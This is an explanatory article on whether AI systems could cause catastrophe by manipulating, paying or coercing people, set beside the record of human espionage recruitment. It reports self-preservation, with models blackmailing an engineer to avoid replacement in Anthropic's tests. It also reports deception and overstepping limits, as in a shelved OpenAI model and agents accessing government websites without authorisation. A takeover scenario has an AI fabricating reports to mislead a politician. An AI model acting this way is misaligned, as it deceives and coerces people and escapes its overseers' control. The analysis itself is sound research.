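# Manipulation of humans by AI as a route to catastrophe, compared with human-run influence and espionage operations

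## What is meant by manipulation, recruitment and catastrophe?

Manipulation of humans by AI could lead to catastrophe if an AI system got people to carry out acts that cause harm on an enormous scale. The system would not need a body or a weapon. It could persuade people, lie to them, pay them or threaten them, either to pursue a goal of its own or because a human operator told it to. Spies, saboteurs and propagandists have long used these methods, and their record gives some idea of what the methods can and cannot do. Experiments on AI systems, most of them from the last few years, provide further evidence. The two kinds of evidence are hard to compare without agreed terms, because people use the word "manipulation" for anything from a sales pitch to blackmail.

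The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. Chatbots are the most familiar example. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision, using tools such as email, web browsers and payment accounts. Unlike a chatbot, which usually has to wait for someone to start a conversation, an agent can look for people, write to them first and send them money.

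### Forms of influence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Persuasion is rational when the persuader is open about the aim and offers relevant facts and sound reasons, so that the other person is persuaded only if the case survives scrutiny. For example, a fitness coach might show a client the medical evidence for exercise. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, such as by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The same coach would be manipulating the client by shaming their body. Both examples come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), which uses them to show how easily honest and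 manipulative persuasion mix in practice. Deception is a form of manipulation in which one person deliberately causes another to believe something false, as when a man selling a used car swears that it has never been in a crash, although it has.

Coercion falls outside persuasion in this scheme because it forcibly narrows a person's options. The scheme has no category for payment. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* gives the usual test in philosophy for telling threats from offers. A threat is a proposal to make you worse off if you refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make you better off if you agree. "Your money or your life" is a threat, and a robber who says it is coercing the victim. "Work for me and I will pay you" is an offer, the ordinary form of inducement.

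The test's result depends on what "worse off" is compared with. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes not to, provided the slave does as he asks. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Some philosophers also hold that an offer is coercive when the person making it is blocking every better option. That would include a recruiter who offers badly paid work to someone he is keeping out of other jobs. Blackmail is also hard to classify, because the blackmailer may threaten to do something legitimate, such as telling the police about a real crime.

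Philosophers have not settled what manipulation is either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most theories into those that define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. Defining it as trickery leaves out a teenager who nags for a new phone, and defining it as pressure leaves out tricks that put nobody under pressure. The definition matters a great deal for ethics and for anyone drafting a law, but it matters less for the question of catastrophe. If someone is persuaded to open the gate of a chemical plant, the gate is open whether they were persuaded by a guilt trip or a sound argument.

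Measuring manipulation requires separating propensity, which is how often a system tries to manipulate, from efficacy, which is how often the attempt changes beliefs or behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity as the share of a model's replies that contained at least one of eight cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. For efficacy, they compared people who had talked to the model with people who had only read fixed information cards. High propensity did not reliably go with high efficacy in their experiments, so a count of manipulative sentences is a poor guide to the danger. Their efficacy figure also includes honest persuasion, because a participant who changed course after hearing a good argument counts the same as one who did so out of fear.

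### Recruitment, with or without persuasion

A recruit is a person an operation gets to act on its behalf. Intelligence services call this person an agent, which can be confused with an AI agent. A handler finds, directs and pays recruits, and could in principle be an AI system.

An insider is a person with authorised access to something valuable or dangerous, such as a bank clerk or a laboratory technician. Journalists and researchers use the term "disposable agent" for an untrained person hired, usually online, for one or a few acts of sabotage. An unwitting participant does not know that they are working for an operation, like a courier who delivers a parcel without knowing what is in it or why it is being sent. In false-flag recruitment, recruits know that they are helping someone but are wrong about whom, because the handler pretends to act for a different country, agency or cause. For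 example, a foreign officer poses as a member of a campaign group when recruiting an environmental activist.

Much recruitment is done simply by paying people. Someone who photographs a railway bridge for a few hundred euros may not change their opinions at all. British law takes such payments into account. The factsheets on the UK government's *National Security Bill* list "obtaining a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service" as a state-threat offence alongside espionage and sabotage.

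AI research has paid more attention to persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues left exploitation and physical coercion out of their 2024 framework because they considered such AI capabilities still largely hypothetical. That boundary was sensible for systems that only produced text, but it is harder to defend for an agent with a payment account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, mentions that an agent could order presents for a target or blackmail them. A threat model is an account of who might do harm and by what steps. If it covers only persuasion, it will miss an AI system that hires people by advertising a job, which it could do even if it scored badly on every test of persuasiveness.

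### What operations want from people

Espionage uses people to obtain secrets, and sabotage uses them to do damage. An influence operation is an organised, usually concealed effort to shift the opinions or behaviour of a population or its leaders.

The United Kingdom made similar distinctions when it rewrote its law on state threats in 2023. The factsheet on the UK government's *New espionage offences* lists three: obtaining or disclosing protected information, obtaining or disclosing trade secrets, and assisting a foreign intelligence service. Sabotage is a separate offence, which the explanatory notes to the UK government's *National Security Act 2023* (2023) describe as damage to assets, by cyber-attack or otherwise. Those assets include critical infrastructure, electronic systems and information. Foreign interference is the offence closest to an influence operation, and the UK government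 describes it as conduct that interferes with fundamental rights such as voting and freedom of speech.

These aims require different recruits. A spy typically wants one well-placed person who will stay quiet and supply information for years. A saboteur may need a stranger for a single evening, and an influence operation needs either a large audience or one very powerful reader. The British offences mainly concern foreign states, but a fire set by a recruit does the same damage whether the handler is a state, a criminal gang or an AI program.

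### Misuse and misalignment

Who intends the harm is separate from how it happens. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses "misuse" for cases where a user instructs an AI system to cause harm, and "misalignment" for cases where the system itself knowingly causes harm, in both cases against the developer's intent. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly, to include even a model that training has taught to sincerely believe that some harmful action is good.

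Misuse is better defined as any case in which a human directs an AI to do harm. A definition that required going against the developer's intent would exclude an intelligence service that built its own model for sabotage and then used it for sabotage.

A recruit might see no difference between misuse and misalignment, since the messages and payments could be identical. The difference would matter to the police, because arresting the operator may end misuse, but a misaligned system acting alone has no operator to arrest. Shah and colleagues also imagine a mixed case, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow others to run a copy of it.

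### Three routes to catastrophe

Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of a state's government or lasting loss of human control. Shah and colleagues use a looser term, "severe harm", for incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control more exactly, as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A burnt warehouse or a stolen file can be bad for the people affected but falls far short of catastrophe.

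Influence over people might lead to catastrophe by three routes. In one, people hired or deceived by a handler carry out physical acts. They don't need any special status, but they do have to be in the right place. The result would be a catastrophe only if many such acts added up, for instance by disabling services a whole country depends on, or if a single act set off something that spreads on its own, as a disease does.

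Another route to catastrophe is through insiders who give up access. They may do nothing violent and hand over only a password or a key. The severity depends almost entirely on what they give access to. Lending a colleague a badge is a trivial offence in most offices but a grave one in a laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens.

The remaining route is to change the minds of the public or its leaders. This does not require recruits in the usual sense, because the people persuaded act on their own authority and believe they are right. One voter's change of mind makes little difference, but a head of government who wrongly came to believe that an attack was under way could start a war. A catastrophe by this route would require either a shift in public opinion large enough to bring down a government, or a much smaller shift among the few people whose decisions can kill millions or irreversibly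 give up control.

### Why a belief is not an act, and an act is not a catastrophe

Early work tended to define the problem in terms of belief alone. Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. It also repeats an old warning from the psychology of persuasion that a person may seem convinced but show no lasting change in behaviour.

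There is direct evidence that how much an AI changes people's attitudes can be a poor guide to how much it changes their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk with an AI model for about seven minutes on average. The model either argued for a real petition or, in the control group, talked about something neutral. Persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first study (0.05) and weak in the second (0.18).

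Those correlations come from only fifteen experimental conditions in one study and eight in the other, so the studies could have missed a moderate link. But other results point the same way as the correlations. Packing the conversation with information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. A recruiter would therefore probably gain more from finding sympathisers than from converting opponents. A system can still be good at both changing attitudes and prompting action. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI's advantage over professional fundraisers extended from attitudes to real donations.

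The participants were taking part in a paid survey, and signing the petition required only a name and an email address, whereas arson can lead to years in prison. No ethics board would let researchers persuade volunteers to commit a serious crime, so evidence about acts that carry such risks has to come from real cases.

People can also act without holding the belief that seems to go with the act. The person who photographs the bridge for money doesn't need an opinion about the cause, and the courier believes something false about the parcel. Even honest argument can lead to harm when someone doesn't know a crucial fact. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person who, for good reasons, cooks a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

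Getting from an act to a catastrophe is harder still. Suppose that one stranger in a hundred would agree to do a certain job, and that each decides independently. A handler who asks 500 strangers then has a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one yes. But if a plan needs five particular people to do their part, and each is as likely to fail as to succeed, the plan works only about 3 per cent of the time. Sending many messages is a good way to find one willing stranger, but it helps much less when a plan depends on particular people. It also does nothing about the alarms and emergency services that may keep a completed act from killing anyone.

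## How might an AI cause a catastrophe by manipulating people?

The argument that an AI system could cause a catastrophe through people has five premises:

1. The system has a harmful goal, or a human operator with a harmful goal directs it.
2. It needs people for something it cannot do itself.
3. It can reach enough of the right people and get them to act.
4. Nobody stops it in time.
5. What those people do is enough to cause a catastrophe.

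Misuse and misalignment differ most in the first premise. In misuse a human supplies the goal, and some humans undoubtedly want to do great harm. It is much more disputed whether an AI would develop such a goal in training without the developer wanting it. The third and fifth premises are the same in both cases, while the second and fourth apply somewhat differently. A human operator can do part of the work, including physical tasks, so may need fewer recruits than an AI acting alone. A developer can stop some misuse by closing the operator's account, but a misaligned system may be deceiving the developer who would have to switch it off.

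Multiplying the probabilities of the premises works only if each probability takes the earlier premises into account. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an AI can manipulate the people it needs, and a one in ten chance that nobody stops it. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in a hundred. But an AI that can manipulate its targets may also be able to manipulate the people watching it. In the extreme case, where the same skill determines both outcomes, the chance of both is one in ten.

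### The AI box and what came after

The best-known early version of the idea is a game played in 2002 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought a very intelligent AI kept on a sealed computer, "in a box", would persuade its makers to release it even if they spoke to it only by text. He was arguing with people who thought such an AI would be safe, so he offered to play its part in a private chat of at least two hours. A sceptic would play the gatekeeper, who could release the AI but would receive $10 for not doing so. Yudkowsky played in March and again in July, when the stake was $20, and both gatekeepers let him out. By his own later account, he then played three more games for higher stakes and won only one.

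Both sides promised to keep the conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded the gatekeepers. *Shut up and do the impossible*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, collects some readers' reactions. One reader boasted of being able to type "No" every few minutes while looking at other web pages, which the published rules forbid because the gatekeeper has to stay engaged. Another wondered whether the tests were faked. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

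The rules also make the game a poor model of recruitment. The person playing the AI could not offer the gatekeeper money or make real threats, which leaves out inducement and coercion. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release did not count. The gatekeeper was also the only person entitled to make the decision. The rules mention that a real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone, but treat that as a separate question, even though a recruiter would start with the janitor. The game was easier for the AI than real life in one respect, because the gatekeeper had agreed to keep talking for two hours, while most people who get a strange message can stop replying.

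Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) extended the idea from one gatekeeper to whole societies. It lists "social manipulation" among the abilities that could give an AI enormous power, alongside others such as hacking and strategic planning. An AI that excelled at it could talk its way out of a box, recruit human supporters and persuade governments to take a course of action. Bostrom asked whether an AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a position in which humans could no longer stop it from doing as it wished. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, a sceptical reply to several later writers, points out that much of the case for grave danger depends on such a takeover being plausible.

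In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Kokotajlo considered a future in which software finds the most convincing arguments for whatever conclusion its user wants to promote. He expected progress to be slow and defences to improve, so that societies would reason somewhat worse but not drastically worse. People might even use such tools on themselves to strengthen their faith in an ideology they already held. This argument differs from the one in the five premises because it doesn't require a scheming AI or anyone else who wants a catastrophe. The tools would damage a society's judgement, which could leave it less able to deal with some other danger. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) likewise treated persuasive AI as a problem somewhat distinct from AI systems that seek power for themselves.

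Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argued that a huge population of AI systems, each only about as capable as a person, could defeat humanity if they worked together. Lacking bodies would not stop them, it argued, because they could recruit human allies through persuasion, deception, threats, or a sincere promise to treat their helpers well afterwards. These methods are much closer to how spies recruit people than anything in the AI-box game.

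*Artificial Influence* describes a slower loss of control. If machines held most of a society's persuasive power, human beliefs might come to follow whatever suited the machines or the few people running them. Companies would have commercial reasons to stop their systems from telling obvious lies, but much weaker reasons to stop plausible lies that users were unlikely to catch. The paper also describes a small real case from 2022, when Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, though nobody had designed it to persuade him of this, and he went public after Google placed him on leave. The chatbot had changed the mind of someone inside the company, although he did not help it escape Google's control.

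### How persuasive would the AI have to be?

The AI-box game suggests that an AI would need to be extraordinarily skilled at manipulation. Much of the recent dispute, largely in online forums for AI safety research, is over whether an AI only slightly better than humans at manipulation could succeed if people already trusted it.

People who think an AI could cause a catastrophe this way argue that it would already be working for its target, summarising documents, drafting replies and giving advice that usually turned out to be right. After a year of this, the target would have good reason to believe it. The AI would also have a lot of influence over what the target read. The lie itself could be modest. For example, the AI could tell a politician that a certain colleague is disloyal, which politicians sometimes come to believe on their own. The target would have to be on guard all the time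 because the AI could wait for a good moment to lie.

Sceptics reply that human advisers have always been in this position. Technical experts exaggerate the threats they study, and leaders trust some experts too much and others too little, yet democracies have survived. The sceptics think AI advisers would be a similar nuisance until the world became too complicated for leaders to follow, even with rival advisers helping them. Leaders would then defer to AI about almost everything. The sceptics accept that this would be dangerous, but don't think it should be called "persuasion".

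A human adviser usually advises only a few people, who do most of their own fact-checking. One AI model could advise thousands of officials at once and do their fact-checking too. A rival company's AI might expose its lies, unless the two systems colluded or the officials had stopped listening to the rival. The outcome would then depend less on how well the AI argued than on whether someone with independent information was still involved in the decision. The institutions that use the AI largely control that.

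A small advantage might also be enough if it let a likeable AI hold together a handful of capable people who would not otherwise have worked with one another. The AI would not have to be cleverer than they were. Each of them would trust the AI and, through it, the others. Many human leaders do little more than this. This version of the argument depends on a separate question, which is whether people with useful skills would become attached enough to an AI to take serious risks for it.

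### A scenario, step by step

One published scenario concerns a politician and a longtime adviser. It is set when AI systems outperform people at every job that can be done remotely and speed up AI research a hundredfold, so it is not meant to describe current models.

The AI's goal is to have the adviser removed. A foreign state may have tampered with the AI's training to give it a secret loyalty, or the AI may be seeking power for itself (premise 1). The AI has no authority to remove the adviser, but the politician has that authority (premise 2).

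The politician has learned to listen to the AI. They once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and their state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Their approval rating collapsed, and the AI spent hours helping them recover. Now it tells them that the adviser is secretly undermining them. Over the next month, other evidence seems to support this. The chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think-tank report fabricated by the AI includes compelling graphs that make the adviser's foreign-policy suggestions look consistently bad. The politician also receives constituent emails, some of them real, demanding action on the issue the adviser said to ignore (premise 3).

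The politician responsibly asks the AI for the evidence on the other side, and it gives them the weakest counterarguments available. The sources all seem to agree, but they lead back to the same system, so comparing them doesn't help (premise 4).

If the politician now dismisses the adviser, that is unfair but nowhere near a catastrophe. Premise 5 requires many such decisions, each survivable on its own, that together remove the people who would have noticed that the AI could not be trusted. This is the least developed step. The fourth step is also weaker than it looks, because the scenario deliberately leaves out precautions and supposes that different AI systems may collude. A phone call to the think tank might expose the plot, as might a second opinion from another company's model if the systems didn't collude.

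### Would an AI system try?

The best-known evidence on AI models' willingness to manipulate people comes from experiments published in 2025 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's account of the original test, in which it gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails. The emails implied that an engineer was about to replace the model with a newer one and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

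Anthropic then tested 16 models and found the same behaviour in other companies' models. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* gives blackmail rates of 65 to 96 per cent for leading models from major companies, in a version of the test where models faced both the threat of replacement and a conflict over goals. Models in these tests also leaked defence blueprints and, in extreme scenarios, took actions that could have led to a person's death.

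The test situation was artificial. The model read emails that revealed both a threat to its existence and a secret it could use against the person responsible, a combination few real inboxes contain. A model trained on a great deal of fiction might have continued the story the way such stories usually go, or treated the situation as a test in which nobody could get hurt. The percentages therefore don't show how often a model in ordinary use would blackmail someone, but they are much better evidence that the safety training of the time did not reliably prevent coercion, even when no user had asked for it.

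The experiments also measured only the models' propensity to blackmail. No real engineer received a threat, so the results don't show whether one would have given in. An engineer might instead confess to the affair, tell a colleague, or carry on with the replacement, so it is risky for an AI to blackmail someone who can switch it off.

More recent evidence comes from GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than OpenAI's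 previous models. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Japan Today).

Astra's two faults, deceiving users about tasks and being too persistent in following instructions, would make a bad plan harder to stop, because supervisors have less chance to intervene when a system oversteps its instructions and hides it. Still, deceiving a user about a task falls far short of recruiting a stranger, and being too persistent in following instructions does not mean that an AI has a harmful goal of its own. Testing revealed the problem before release. Jackson credits OpenAI with acting on the results but objects that such a decision should not be left to a private company.

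### Does persuasion have a low ceiling?

One objection to this argument is that persuasion has limits. Humans have been persuading one another, and learning to resist persuasion, for as long as they have had language, and their survival and status have often depended on it. They were never under comparable pressure to be good at higher mathematics, so AI might far surpass mathematicians and still be only a little more persuasive than a good salesman. Societies also adapt in a way that software does not, because people tell one another about strange experiences and become wary. Adults have been hard to convert to religions, and much of the growth of religions has come from births, conquest and adoption by rulers.

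Most people who aim to take over a large state get nowhere. Lenin and Napoleon both succeeded, though Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance. People often argue from such successes that an AI could gain at least as much power by manipulating people, but this leaves out the many who failed. An AI could back several ambitious people at once and drop those who failed, which would improve the odds that one succeeds but also create more people who might find out what is going on and report it.

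The objection is strongest against the AI-box version of the argument, in which one determined person has to give way in a single conversation. It is weaker elsewhere. AI models have already outdone professional fundraisers at getting people to donate, so for some requests the limit on persuasion is no lower than the level of skilled humans. A handler can also look for people who are already willing, or pay people to cooperate. Deception doesn't depend on eloquence in the same way as argument, because an employee who believes that a forged instruction came from the boss will follow it just as they would a real one.

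### Why would such a capable AI need people?

An AI that could outwit governments could presumably also break into computer systems and control robots, so it is not obvious why it would use human helpers. One takeover scenario began as a military coup but was changed to a gradual political rise through persuasion, because an AI able to defeat an army with robots could probably get its way by less heavy-handed means. In such a scenario, the AI uses people because it is convenient, and could manage without them.

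But an AI might plan and write very well long before it could do skilled physical work. Laboratories that can engineer new organisms took many years to build, and they rely on practical knowledge that their staff have never fully written down. Some powers, such as signing an order or opening a secure door, also belong to people by law or by design. An AI that got rid of power station workers before robots could replace them would soon lose its electricity.

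There could therefore be a period when an AI can direct people but still needs them. It might use that period to become less dependent on them, for example by persuading everyone that AI is now safe and that robots should be built as fast as possible. This would be hard to recognise as manipulation, because honest people would make the same case if AI really were safe.

The objection narrows the argument. Manipulation matters most for systems in that middle range, and nobody knows how long AI would stay there. A more capable system would also have other routes to catastrophe, so blocking manipulation might not help much. The objection does little to weaken the argument about misuse, because human operators need other people whatever their software can do.

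## How do intelligence services recruit people with access to secrets?

Someone exposed as a spy for a foreign country usually loses their job and reputation, often spends years in prison, and in some countries may be executed. Intelligence services still find people willing to take these risks, and court records and memoirs describe many of the cases in detail. These cases are good evidence on whether a handler can get a particular kind of person to act, because only a few people can copy the papers in a given safe, whereas a handler who wants a fire set can try one stranger after another online.

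### The recruitment cycle

CIA officers call the process of recruiting and running spies the agent recruitment cycle. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Randy Burkett, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, divides it into six steps. Officers spot someone who may have access to information their government wants, then assess whether the person has that access and what might motivate them to spy. They develop a relationship, which can look like an ordinary friendship or business contact, and only later ask the person to spy. They then handle the recruit, which means training them, setting tasks and collecting the results. Eventually the officer passes the recruit to a colleague or ends the relationship.

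Most of this is slow office work. Burkett writes that for every hour on the street, an officer spends many more writing up the last meeting, preparing for the next and looking for new sources. The recruit has to keep doing well in the ordinary job that provides the access while leading a secret second life. Some recruits burn out, or make so many mistakes that the officer has to suspend contact for the safety of both.

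*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes a case that shows how much time and money recruitment can take. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman, worked for a contact in the Chinese government. In the late 1990s he began buying "opinion papers" on Asia from a neighbour, James Fondren, a retired air force officer who was trying to start a consulting business. Kuo paid $800 to $1,500 a paper and was the only client Fondren ever had. Fondren did not return to government work and regain a Top Secret clearance until 2001. Some of the later papers contained classified material.

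In 2006 Kuo also befriended Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst. Kuo paid for restaurants, trips to Las Vegas and Bergersen's gambling there, and suggested he might make him a partner in a defence consulting firm. This was a false-flag recruitment, because Bergersen believed the information he gave Kuo was going to Taiwan. The operation lasted less than two years. The FBI had found Kuo's name in the address book of a suspect in another case, and it filmed Kuo putting a bundle of banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket.

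### Two accounts of why people spy

Officers traditionally use the acronym MICE to explain why people spy. It stands for money, ideology, compromise and ego. Compromise means blackmail or other coercion. Ego covers vanity and the resentment of someone whose employer has passed them over. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the CIA in the 1950s to keep both a wife and a mistress. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years out of conviction, without a salary from Havana. Mulligan (2026) still uses the list in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, calling the four motives the "classic pillars".

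Burkett thinks MICE is no longer useful. It focuses officers on people's weaknesses and can lead them to treat a committed recruit as hired help. It also does little to explain why someone carries on for years. Burkett would replace it with six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's book *Influence* (1984), which form the acronym RASCLS. People tend to return favours (reciprocation), defer to those who seem to be in charge (authority), want what may soon be unavailable (scarcity), try to act in line with what they have already said or done (commitment and consistency), go along with people they like (liking), and look to others to see how to behave (social proof).

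Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and offered information for $50,000 to avoid bankruptcy. He meant to do this only once. Victor Cherkashin, the embassy's head of counterintelligence, paid him and then told him that the Soviets' only concern was his safety, and that they could protect him better if they knew who might give him away. Ames wrote down the names of almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union. By the time of his arrest in 1994, he had earned an estimated $2.7 million.

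Money explains why Ames went to the embassy, but it doesn't explain as well why he gave away far more than he had planned to sell, so Burkett has a point. Ames also wanted the money partly as proof that he was not a failure, later saying he had wanted it "because of what it said about me". But the account of the conversation comes from Cherkashin's memoir, and a recruiter has an obvious reason to credit his own skill for a volunteer's treachery.

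A more general problem with the case for RASCLS is that Burkett applies the principles to operations that worked, and almost any success will fit at least one of the six. An officer who did favours for fifty officials and got nothing in return would not appear in the article. Cialdini did run experiments, but the requests in this kind of research are usually small. In one story Burkett repeats, a Boy Scout offered Cialdini a five-dollar circus ticket and, when he hesitated, sold him two chocolate bars at a dollar each. Nobody has shown that the principles work equally well when the request is to commit a crime that can bring a life sentence.

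During the Korean War, Chinese interrogators got some captured American airmen to confess on film to dropping germ bombs. Burkett attributes the confessions to a series of small steps in which the prisoners first admitted that life in the United States was not perfect, then wrote the admission down, expanded it and defended it. However, these men were captives and could not walk away from the conversation as an official at a dinner party can.

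### What the American cases show

Herbig's study of 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences allows a rough test of both accounts. It comes from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre. The table adds up Herbig's figures, grouping people by when they began. There is no record of whether two of them volunteered.

| | 1947–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
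| People in the study | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| **How they began** | | | | |
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 | 120 |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 26 | 15 | 16 | 57 |
| Recruited by friends or family | 7 | 12 | 11 | 30 |
| **Only or strongest motive** | | | | |
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Resentment, usually of an employer | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
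| Wish to please someone | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

In the known American cases, about 58 per cent of spies volunteered, and foreign intelligence services recruited only 28 per cent. Money was the strongest motive for about half. MICE (money, ideology, compromise, ego) therefore includes the most common motive but gives compromise too much prominence. Coercion was the strongest motive for only five people, all of whom began before 1980. Services might avoid it because, according to Burkett, people who spy under threat are resentful and do just enough to escape punishment. Burkett also says that CIA training actively discourages it. The AI models that threatened to expose an engineer's affair used coercion, which played very little part in these cases.

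MICE also leaves out the wish to please a friend, lover or relative. This wish was the strongest motive for 19 people. In Herbig's count of all motives, including minor ones, its share rose from 6 per cent in the earliest group to 16 per cent in the most recent. This supports Burkett's view that liking matters.

The figures on motive are uncertain because the coders usually had to rely on press reports and court papers, and spies tend to describe their motives favourably after their arrest. The share of volunteers may also be too high. Many volunteers telephoned or walked into embassies that the FBI was watching, so they were probably easier to catch than people an officer had approached with care. The most recent group also includes more leakers and people who broke export laws, who may never have dealt with an intelligence officer. That cannot explain why volunteers and recruits were almost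 equal in number in the first group but volunteers were well ahead in the 1980s, because about 95 per cent of people in those two groups committed traditional espionage.

### Recruiting people before they have access

An intelligence service that cannot find a disloyal official can recruit someone who may later gain access to secrets. In the 1930s, Soviet intelligence recruited five young men who had studied at Cambridge: Kim Philby, Donald Maclean, Guy Burgess, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross. Philby had no secrets to offer when Arnold Deutsch, a Soviet intelligence officer, recruited him in 1934. He hid his communism, and in 1940 he joined MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. He did so well that he became a candidate to lead it. He came under suspicion in 1951 but did not flee to Moscow until 1963.

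Philby was already a committed communist, so Deutsch did not have to convert him. The economic depression and the rise of fascism had drawn many students of that generation to the left without any help from Soviet officers. Deutsch offered Philby a way to act on his beliefs, and Soviet intelligence was prepared to wait six years for the result.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, sometimes had to create the motive as well. Its foreign intelligence branch sent men, later known as "Romeos", to start relationships with women who worked in West German government offices or might later do so. Gabriele Gast, a West German doctoral student, met one of these men on a research trip to East Germany in 1968 and fell in love with him. She agreed to help the Stasi, joined West Germany's foreign intelligence service in 1973 and passed on its secrets until 1990. Nothing suggests that she would have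 become a spy if she had not met him. This is probably as close as a service can come to turning someone with no wish to spy into a spy, and a man had to keep up a deception in his private life for years to gain a single source.

### Recruiting by job advert

Professional networking sites have made it much easier to spot and assess people, because users list their employers, assignments and skills. In 2017 a Chinese recruiter used LinkedIn to contact Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who was deep in debt. Mallory sold secrets within months, and a US court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

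Other online recruitments have taken longer. The Justice Department's *Department of State employee sentenced for transmitting national defense information* (2025) describes how Michael Schena, who had a Top Secret clearance, began selling sensitive information in April 2022 to people he had met online. Two of them said they worked for international consulting companies. In August 2024 he met someone at a hotel in Peru who gave him $10,000 and a phone. That October, two and a half years after the first contact, he photographed and sent at least four secret documents. The following February a surveillance camera recorded him photographing seven more, and the FBI seized the phone before he could send them. He was sentenced to four years in prison.

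The pay in such cases can be low. Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor whose recruitment also began on social media, earned a little over $12,000 for information about ships, according to TribLive's *Former Navy sailor sentenced to 16 years for selling information about ships*.

Recruiters now also use job adverts to attract people with access to secrets. In June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that China's military intelligence services had placed thousands of adverts on job platforms. According to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*, officers posing as consultants rank applicants by their likely access, interview them online and commission a trial report. They then say the client wants more privileged information, and offer more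 money for more sensitive material. Payments range from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report. China's foreign ministry called the allegation "entirely fabricated".

A week later the Justice Department announced the seizure of 13 websites of fake consulting companies, some of which had used AI-generated photographs. The people behind the sites deny that any foreign government was involved.

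The warnings show that recruiters are trying hard, but contain little about how often they succeed. CSIS, Canada's security service, says in its statement *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026) that applicants often have no direct access to classified information, so recruiters press them for unpublished material on policy or military matters instead. Many applicants may do no more than write a routine report for unusually high pay. The agencies have not published how many went on to betray a secret.

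### How often does recruitment fail?

Outsiders cannot calculate how often recruitment attempts fail, because services do not publish how many people turned them down. Someone who ignores a message or drops a new friend usually leaves no public trace. If an officer approached a hundred officials and recruited one, the public record might include only the official who was recruited.

More is known about people who had already decided to spy. Investigators stopped about a quarter of the people in Herbig's study (54 of 209) before they passed on anything. That share was 9 per cent in the earliest group and 39 per cent in the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets and usually failed. Of the 172 people whose payments are known, 94 received nothing, about half of them because the authorities caught them first.

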